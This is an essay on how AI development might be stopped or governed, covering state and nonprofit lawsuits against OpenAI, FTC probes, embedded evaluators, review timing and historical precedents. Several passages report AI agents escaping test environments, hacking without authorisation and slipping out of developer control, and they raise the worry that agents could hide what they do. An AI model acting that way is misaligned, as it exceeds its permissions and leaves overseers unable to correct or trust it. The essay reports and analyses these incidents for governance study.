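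In California, a nonprofit can sometimes sue over a company's conduct because it spent its own resources responding to it. In 2023 the state's supreme court heard the case of a doctors' association whose staff had spent some 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that such spending could count as a loss if it served the group's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court was much stricter in 2024, when it ruled that groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing by spending money to oppose it. Nonprofits that want to challenge AI development on this basis therefore have a better chance in California's courts than in federal court.

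These groups still have to connect their spending to the conduct they want to stop. If Heat Initiative, which works to protect children online, worked on chatbots that are already on sale, that would be weak support for an order against models that do not exist yet. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so it may struggle to show that AI risk diverted it from its plans. Public Citizen, which campaigns on many subjects, might find this easier to prove.

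If the case gets past standing, the judge will have to decide how far nuisance law extends. California's courts have interpreted it broadly. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. Oklahoma's supreme court interpreted it more narrowly in 2021, throwing out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker because nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products.

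The hacking incidents help the nonprofits' case because they have already happened, but they may not justify a complete freeze. A judge could instead order stronger barriers between test models and the internet. The nonprofits respond that better barriers would not be enough because there is no reliable way to control these systems. Much of the case for a freeze depends on whether they can prove that, and expert witnesses will surely disagree.

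This suit has one advantage over Florida's because the nonprofits' proposed order would bind all five leading American developers, so none would have to stop while the other four continued. But the judge would need evidence against each company, and one with no known escapes might win its part of the case and keep developing.

### More states and a federal inquiry

In a letter dated 3 August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) had first warned Altman that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe posed an imminent risk. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that they demanded an immediate end to internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. Such a letter cannot force a company to comply, but it can put the company on notice of a lawsuit.

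Six of the 15 states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) went on to sue OpenAI. They and two other states, Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate cases in their own courts on 14 October. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and endangering children. Most of the orders they want concern the chatbot, but some would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Researchers have no agreed test for this alignment, so each judge could apply a different standard.

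California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His case is narrower than the nonprofits', but it concerns how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models, so it is much closer to frontier development than the eight states' cases. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during experiments, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, but he has not asked for a general freeze.

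California has a lot to lose from suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued anyway, which makes it harder to dismiss the case as hostility to the industry.

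The fines may not deter OpenAI, depending on how the judge counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named as defendants would together owe $400,000. If each customer who saw a misleading promise counted as a violation instead, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

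The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act nationwide. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had begun an inquiry that summer and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

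The FTC can act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, even before the injury occurs. Its inquiries often end in a settlement that binds a company for 20 years. Private citizens cannot sue under the same law, so they depend on the agency to enforce it. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic members in 2025, so it is doubtful that the agency would check a president who wants AI companies to move fast.

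### Courts as a place to decide

| Case | Who would be bound | Limit sought on development |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | No new models without independent approval |
| Eight states | OpenAI | In some cases, no self-improving models unless they are aligned with human values |
| Nonprofits | Five American developers | No new frontier models and no AI that improves itself without oversight |
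| California | OpenAI | Safer training and testing |

OpenAI has protections in these cases that Anthropic did not have when it received the Commerce Department's secret letter in June. Each plaintiff must set out its claims, OpenAI can answer them, and the losing side can usually appeal. A judge who imposed a ban would normally have to explain why. Pettit would count this in favour of the courts, at least for people who can get a case heard.

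Lawsuits can also reveal information that companies would rather keep private. Florida's complaint quotes from the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in which he considered whether to "just flip to a for-profit". The diary became public through Musk's earlier suit against the company. Bonta complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A judge could order the company to produce more, though trade secrets might stay sealed.

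Judges have few technical staff, but they can appoint neutral experts or put someone in charge of carrying out an order. In 2006, a federal judge gave control of medical care in California's prisons to a court-appointed manager, an arrangement that was still in place nearly two decades later. So courts can supervise a complicated institution, but AI development may be harder to supervise than prison medical care because the technology changes every few months.

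A harder problem is that nuisance law can require a judge to decide how much risk is acceptable. California argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. That is an ordinary legal judgement when it concerns a few badly designed experiments, but extending it to all frontier development raises much the same question that Altman and Brockman said society must answer. The Florida court considering whether OpenAI may build new models serves three counties. Voters there elect its judges, and the governor fills vacancies between elections, so people outside Florida have no say in choosing them.

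In a similar dispute in 2004, eight states and New York City asked a federal judge to limit carbon emissions from five power companies, calling them a public nuisance. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2011 because Congress had given the job of regulating those emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had scientific and economic resources that judges lacked. AI developers cannot make quite the same argument now, since no federal agency has comparable power over frontier AI and the plaintiffs rely on state law. They could try if Congress gave an agency that power, unless the statute expressly preserved such lawsuits.

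Judges also decide only the cases that people bring. Pusateri said California appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta's office had been examining Anthropic too. Other developers' similar problems are a poor defence for OpenAI if it broke the law, but they make it unlikely that one judgment would slow the industry.

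In another case, a proposed class action, AI users accuse the leading companies of breaking antitrust law by collaborating, and a federal judge has refused to separate SpaceX's AI business from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. One California court may therefore consider whether five developers must all stop while another considers whether they have already cooperated too much, and neither judge is responsible for reconciling the two cases.

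## Whether a decision can be stopped or reversed in time

The nonprofits' lawsuit could take years, and by the time a judge rules, the five companies may have replaced every model the complaint describes. A power to stop a decision does little good if nobody can use it until the decision has taken effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore count people as controlling an AI system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop and reverse that decision while doing so still makes a difference.

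The paper is about institutions and assumes that the off switch works. That is a big assumption, because even a powerful official would have no evidence to act on if an agent hid what it was doing.

### Three questions and three measures

They want every developer to answer three questions in public, and they propose a measure to go with each.

| Question | Proposed measure | What a company can do alone | What needs outsiders |
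|---|---|---|---|
| Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes? | A named owner for every important decision | Record its decisions and publish summaries | A reader of the full record who can order a review |
| Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? | A supervisor with power to stop it | Publish a map of who holds which powers | A contract that gives the supervisor that power |
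| What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? | Two published times, one for building a model and one for checking it | Publish both, with a rule about which checks must come before the next step | A penalty for breaking the rule |

Suppose a researcher warns that a test environment may leak onto the internet, and Maya, the head of research, runs the test anyway. Under the first measure, a record made before the test would show the warning, Maya's answer and whether anyone could still halt the test. The public summary would name Maya but not the researcher, so junior staff could object without being punished for it. If the test went wrong, reviewers would ask whether Maya had handled the warning properly as well as whether she had been unlucky. The paper has good reason to judge the decision rather than the outcome, because a surgeon judged by outcomes can lower his death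 rate by refusing the sickest patients.

The record would also cover AI agents, which keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running. The company had an interest in that result, and the paper treats it as rough.

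For the third measure, building time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Checking time is the time an independent team takes to complete a review that an independent body has defined in advance. The two times can show whether a company is building up *review debt*, which means starting on a new model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. They don't measure safety, because a long review can still be a bad one.

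Banks, airlines and hospitals have used versions of these ideas for decades, but no frontier developer has tried them together. The paper acknowledges that the theories it draws on don't establish that the measures will work. Three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might gain if companies adopted the practice. For now, the paper asks companies only to publish their answers, which a company could do next week. Publishing them would give customers and investors something to question, but it would not give anyone outside the company new power.

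### What the companies have given evaluators

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels still need its permission to publish.

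OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six at Apollo Research has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is examining one large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the job an embedded evaluator was mainly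 supposed to do. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still widen them.

Google, Meta and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Google and Meta let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. Outsiders learn about one period from such a pilot, whereas a resident team could notice when something changes.

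### Evaluators and bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing inspectors inside large banks. The two are similar in the access they give but differ in most other ways.

| | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic | The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The state, or a levy on banks | Donors | A fund that all the developers pay into |
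| Access | A place inside the bank and a legal right to its records | Close to an employee's, by agreement | An employee's, by contract |
| Escalation | A question, then a warning, then an order | Publication | A senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step |
| Power to act | Can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw a licence | None | Can stop a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of agents outside a sealed test environment |

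METR's *Featured Research* states that the evaluator takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR (2026). A developer therefore can't put METR out of business by withholding a fee, but it could end the access that METR's work depends on.

The consulting firm Accenture is much less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will pay the firm directly. The two companies already run a business group together. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business, and Accenture does not meet that standard.

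The number of researchers also matters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six researchers can still find serious problems, but a clean report from them would be weaker evidence than one from a bank's examiners.

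A supervisor can have powers without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined a member when rumours spread about it, published what it found, and could suspend or expel the bank. This worked because each bank needed the others to settle its payments. Frontier developers don't depend on one another like this, so a developer that disliked a supervisor's order could leave a voluntary scheme and carry on. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could discourage developers from leaving by dealing only with supervised companies.

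In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Governments are the outsiders who can. The US government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market. Courts may also stop more in the future. These governments and courts are far removed from the training runs and internal tests where evaluators now work.

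### Late recognition and missing evidence

The OpenAI incident of 2026 shows how slowly people can recognise a problem even with full access, though one case can't show how long recognition usually takes. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The power to stop the agents would have been no use in May because nobody yet knew there was a reason to use it. A supervisor would have helped only if its job included following up small anomalies.

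METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied on internal evidence from about 15 staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. METR reported a roughly twofold speed-up, but would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. METR's view of what might hold progress back also changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an evaluator with partial access could easily have reached a different conclusion.

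The public can check little of this, because Anthropic could redact anything in METR's roughly 100-page report and removed most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

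Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reason to withhold the evidence from rivals, but not from a regulator that can keep it confidential. METR has seen the evidence but has no power to stop anything, and the officials who can stop a model may not have seen it. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. METR's embedded team works under a separate agreement that gives it stronger rights to publish. But Anthropic can still remove details of model architecture, which an explanation of why training has become faster might well include.

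### A model that outruns its review

METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October. METR was studying the pace of research, not deciding whether a model was safe, but the dates suggest that a developer can finish training at least one new model during a thorough outside study.

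Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0, and outside reviewers need 77 days to examine it. The company's staff could build a successor in 90 days with the help of an older model, or in 45 days with the new one. If they start using the new one immediately, the reviewers will report on a model that the company replaced 32 days earlier.

If the same team reviews every model in turn, it falls another 32 days behind with each one. It would finish reviewing the fourth model 173 days after that model was ready, and by then the company would have built three more.

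If a rule makes the company wait before using the new model for this work, each day of waiting (up to 90) delays the successor by half a day, because the new model doubles the speed of the work. After a wait of *w* days, the successor is ready on day 45 + *w*/2.

| Wait before the new model may help | Successor is ready | Review ends, on day 77 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 45 | 32 days too late |
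| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | Day 52 | 25 days too late |
| 60 days | Day 75 | 2 days too late |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 13 days before the successor is ready |

On these figures, Anthropic's own wait gives the reviewers only one extra week. They need a wait of at least 64 days to keep up with successive models. Amodei's proposed legal wait is about the right length. It would last 60 to 90 days, and the agency in charge could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

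But a wait restricts only the use of the new model. If the review took 120 days, the staff could still finish the successor on day 90 with the older model, however long the wait was. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead make the next big step depend on completing the specified checks. Because a company in a hurry would then want those checks to be few and easy, the independent body would define them and the supervisor would keep the times.

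Reviewers could also save time by agreeing in advance which changes need no new review. Rost describes how the American regulator of medical devices does this for products that change after approval. The method suits devices with one narrow task, and the regulator had not yet authorised any that use generative AI. Frontier developers often don't know what a new model will be able to do, so they could promise much less about it in advance than device makers can about their products.

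### Employees who object

Outside reviewers rely on employees to tell them where to look. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the summer's incident. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

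OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that, by the company's account, the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees, because someone who doesn't know which rule Korbak broke may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, but this would mean little if a manager could later punish them for doing so.

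Rosenbacke and colleagues base their model of protection on Toyota, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. They also propose that only people whose pay and promotion don't depend on a decision going ahead should challenge it. California's SB 53 gives some legal protection to safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Nonprofits like METR are not on that list, so an employee who warned only METR's researchers might have no protection under this law.

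### What makes reversal expensive

Contracts for chips and data centres are an example of Collingridge's dilemma, since a company signs them before anyone knows whether it will need to slow down. If Anthropic spread its estimated $517 billion of agreements evenly over five years, it would owe about $283 million a day. If a quarter of that paid for training, a 90-day halt to training would mean that about $6.4 billion of computing power could not be used as planned.

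The loss could be much smaller, because the company could use many of the same chips to serve customers. But the company may have counted on income from the next model to pay for those chips. A supervisor who ordered a halt would face managers, lenders and shareholders who all had money at stake. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's share filing warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. That warning should help the company if shareholders sue over a pause.

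A company can drop its promises as its spending grows. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered Calvin with examples of the company being cautious to its own disadvantage, including the delay to Mythos. These examples show that the company sometimes holds back, but outsiders can't force it to keep doing so.

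### Capture, disuse and political use

One objection to a stop power is that the industry would end up controlling it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. For example, the American aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. If developers paid supervisors through a pooled fund, no single developer could cut off a supervisor it disliked, but all the developers together could still keep the fund small. Setting their contributions by law would be safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also make supervisors wait before taking a job with a company they had supervised.

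A supervisor may also never use its strongest power. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its lesser powers, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Stock exchanges avoid this hesitation by fixing a trigger in advance. American exchanges halt trading when the main share index falls 7% in a day. AI has no equally clear measure of danger, so somebody would still have to judge whether a model had met the trigger. The paper proposes requiring supervisors to record their decisions not to act, which would at least let others question those decisions before a disaster.

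The third danger is that officials stop a company for political reasons, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is real evidence of this danger. Judge Lin called the government's justification "slim". MINT Research (2026) notes that all of it came from one four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The kind of decision record Rosenbacke and colleagues want would have exposed this immediately, because officials would have had to write down their reasons before acting.

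They would allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, and they would give the company a fast appeal. Under such a rule, Lutnick could still have taken Fable offline in one evening in June, but to keep it offline for 19 days he would have had to convince someone outside the Commerce Department. This protects a company only if the president can't dismiss the people who hear the appeal, the way Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats in 2025.

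## How rules can hold while people disagree about ultimate ends

A limit on how far AI may go has to last through elections and changes of leadership, among people who want opposite things, whereas an emergency stop may last only a few weeks while officials and a company argue over the evidence. Ana, who wants superintelligence, and Ben, who wants nobody ever to build it, could both support a 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor. Whether that rule would survive their disagreement depends partly on why each accepts it.

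### Truces, shared reasons and shared rules

Free societies will always contain conflicting religions and moral outlooks, because only an oppressive state could make everyone share one. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people who differ so deeply can support common institutions.

Rules might hold between people who disagree about ultimate ends through a *modus vivendi*, or truce. Two hostile states, for example, keep a treaty as long as neither gains by breaking it. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler had a duty to suppress false religion, so any toleration between them was safe only until one side became dominant.

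In an *overlapping consensus*, each side supports the rule for its own moral reasons. A believer may defend religious freedom because her faith teaches toleration, and a follower of John Stuart Mill may defend it because he values individuality. Rawls's test is whether each side would still defend the rule after gaining power.

Rawls hoped that people who disagreed about much else could agree on principles of justice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, was more interested in the reverse case, where people agree on a particular rule but not on the principles behind it. He called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. One person wants to protect a rare frog out of duty to nature, another because the frog keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without settling which of them is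 right.

Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted punishments to match how wicked each crime was, but the members ranked crimes differently. Others wanted to deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the number of crimes. The commission gave up on a theory of punishment and based its guidelines mainly on the sentences judges had typically given. Sunstein admits that this may have preserved old prejudices, since people can agree on a bad rule.

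| | Why Ana accepts the 90-day wait | What she does if her side wins power |
|---|---|---|
| Modus vivendi | Ben's side could otherwise impose a ban | Repeals it |
| Overlapping consensus | Her own morality forbids exposing strangers to a danger nobody has examined | Keeps it |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | She thinks the rule sensible and doesn't debate the reasons with Ben | Depends on her reasons |

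Sunstein's category describes how much people have agreed on but not how committed they are to it, so Ana and Ben's agreement could be either a truce or a matter of principle. Neither of them might know which until an election. Rawls thought that a truce could become a consensus over generations as people came to value the institutions it protected, but frontier AI may develop too quickly for that.

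Sunstein also describes agreements on a principle that leave open how to apply it. Legislators often tell an agency to make rules "feasible" or to provide "a margin of safety", and leave others to decide what that means. OpenAI's proposal that limits should rise as safeguards improve is an agreement of this kind. Almost everyone can accept it, but it doesn't forbid anything until someone supplies the numbers.

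### Decisions that bind for now

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that every democratic decision should be provisional, binding people for some period but staying open to challenge later. One reason they give is that people make mistakes, which later evidence may reveal. The other is that people who lose a vote are more likely to accept the result if they have a chance of reversing it.

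Gutmann and Thompson ask opponents to practise an "economy of moral disagreement" by defending a policy in the way that least offends the other side's convictions. Ben could defend the 90-day wait by pointing to faults that testers found in earlier models, without calling Ana reckless. Gutmann and Thompson also allow a government to rely on secret evidence if it has good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. A classified test of an AI's hacking ability could meet that standard, but only if there were a set date for outsiders to examine how officials had used it.

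The 2003 invasion of Iraq is their example of a decision nobody could undo. Reopening the argument could still change later choices, such as how to rebuild the country. That possibility is much less reassuring when the decision is to build something people may be unable to control.

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, apply a similar idea to AI. They suggest that when people can't agree on a decision, the process for making it should be legitimate. They cite work on public health that requires a process to be open to scrutiny, revision and appeal. They concede that people disagree about procedures too, though probably less.

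### From legal theory to AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreement to reconcile two groups of AI researchers. One group worried mostly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the other about what much more advanced systems might do. The paper recommends such an agreement when a theoretical dispute looks hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent.

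For example, both groups might want researchers to think harder before publishing work that others could misuse. Some would be thinking of fraud and disinformation, and others of a future in which anyone can copy a dangerous system. The paper suggests similar cooperation on military AI, disinformation and protecting people from hidden manipulation.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement is brittle, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying, and that it may collapse when AI changes. They see it as a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. It can also be reduced to a vague statement that developers should be responsible, which they call the worst of both worlds because it hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They want agreements to specify concrete measures, such as a certificate that requires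 particular safety tests.

Their two groups had an easier problem than Ana and Ben. A researcher who cares about biased algorithms loses little if a colleague also prevents a future disaster. Ana and Ben want incompatible outcomes, so they can share a rule only while it leaves both outcomes possible.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a Danish proposal, suggests recording disagreement in the document of principles that a national AI model would learn from. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious opposition left after discussion. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, all part of the official text. An underdetermined provision leaves a question for later, such as which country's law applies when a model works across borders.

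Any participant could propose marking a provision as contested, but would have to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that it involves a recognisable group and not just individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts, which evidence could settle. The same people would draft the main and minority versions, so that nobody could weaken the losing side's case by writing it badly. At each scheduled review, a minority version could become the main one. People could also see from the record whether one group always ended up in the minority.

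By these criteria, whether anyone should ever build superintelligence is a contested question. How likely it is to escape human control is a question of fact, so it does not count as contested, however much people argue about it. Separating the two would be useful in any AI law, since legislators could fund research on the question of fact and schedule votes on the question of value.

The paper tests its procedure in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens were acting in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the committee's seats went to people acting in good faith. The result depends heavily on that condition, and the simulation can't show how to meet it. Opposing views are also easier to accommodate in a document than in a company, because a model can explain both sides of a contested provision, while a developer has to decide whether to start a training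 run.

### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in July 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos outside the body, and scientists wanted to study them. An American government board proposed in 1979 that nobody should keep such an embryo alive for more than 14 days. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of 16 people, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist, Anne McLaren.

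The members of a government committee on human fertilisation and embryology didn't agree about what an embryo is. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) records that their feelings were as diverse as the public's, but argues that nearly everyone wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", even if they would put them in different places. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* recounts that the committee declined to say whether an embryo is a person and asked how people should treat it.

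The majority recommended allowing research up to day 14. At about that point a line of cells called the *primitive streak* appears, an early sign that the embryo is starting to develop toward having a brain and spinal cord. It also marks the last stage at which an embryo can split into twins, so some people regard it as the beginning of an individual. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* gives both reasons. A person could accept the limit for either reason, or simply because days are easy to count.

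Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. Many members of the public objected too. Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament's debates, includes a petition from more than 250 people around Margate. They welcomed the committee's view that the embryo's status was a matter of principle for the law to settle, but many such petitioners wanted the law to stop the research. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop it, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later they voted 364 to 193 to allow research, and the 1990 Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days.

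The rule spread to almost every country that specifically permits embryo research, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. But for decades it restricted very little research. When the American board proposed it, scientists could barely keep embryos alive in the laboratory, and *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that 14 days seemed more than enough.

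In 2016, one team in Britain and another in the United States grew human embryos in the lab almost to the 14-day limit, then stopped. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that the British team had to obey the law, but the Americans were following only an international norm. Their restraint is good evidence that a clear limit can hold without a penalty, although they gave up much less than an AI developer would by abandoning a profitable model.

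Scientists soon asked for more time, and *The beginning of becoming a human* observes that at least one article a year has proposed moving the limit since 2016. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research withdrew its support for the limit from its guidelines, which researchers in many countries follow. The society encouraged public discussion of longer experiments and left the decision to each country. *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* notes that several countries have the limit in law, and the society's guidelines could not change those laws.

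Supporters of the limit can worry that it stood for 32 years before it stopped anyone from doing much, and that pressure to relax it began almost immediately afterwards. Opponents can worry that it had no expiry date, so a scientist who thought the original reasons had weakened had to persuade a legislature to reopen a subject most politicians would rather avoid. Thompson and Guttmann, in *The purpose of deliberative democracy, conclusion*, argue that people should always treat the work of a bioethics committee as provisional. A scheduled review would have let Parliament reconsider the limit before anyone was waiting to run an experiment it prohibited.

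### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes two kinds, those that would give bacteria resistance genes their species lacked and those that would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy. The letter asked for caution, but not a halt, with other animal DNA.

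As planned when the pause began, scientists, journalists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss what should replace it. Most participants agreed to resume work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and provided for the use of weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

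Researchers had written most of these rules for themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, objected that the public had to take part in such decisions. Harvard then made little effort to consult the public. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the university used a classified advertisement in a local newspaper to announce a meeting about "renovating" a laboratory, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and a newspaper article about their dispute reached the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci.

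Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but he was right to ask why these experiments should be done in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city used its power over public health to suspend the work and appointed the residents' review board that later approved it. Scheffler writes that the suspension lasted three months, while *A Controversy On Tape* gives six. The longer figure fits better with the board's report, which came out in January 1977.

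The board required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research would be safe for the city, a standard that could have amounted to a ban. After questioning experts for five months, the nine members let the work proceed with more precautions than the NIH required. They also ruled that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their task. A resident who thought scientists were playing God could therefore support the same laboratory rules as one who hoped for new medicines.

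The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that most experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared. Cambridge and its neighbours kept local rules, and by 2024 some ninety communities in the Boston area had them. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, which soon carried out nearly all recombinant DNA work. Scheffler finds that many companies came to prefer places with rules, because investors feared a sudden ban more than known precautions.

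The original pause worked among a small group of academics who depended on public grants and had few products to sell. Frontier developers have far more money at stake, so a request from respected colleagues would probably not hold them back for long. The Cambridge review is a better model for AI in one respect, because it took place under a law that bound the laboratories.

### The parts of a provisional settlement

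Each history suggests what a temporary rule has to specify if people who disagree are to live with it.

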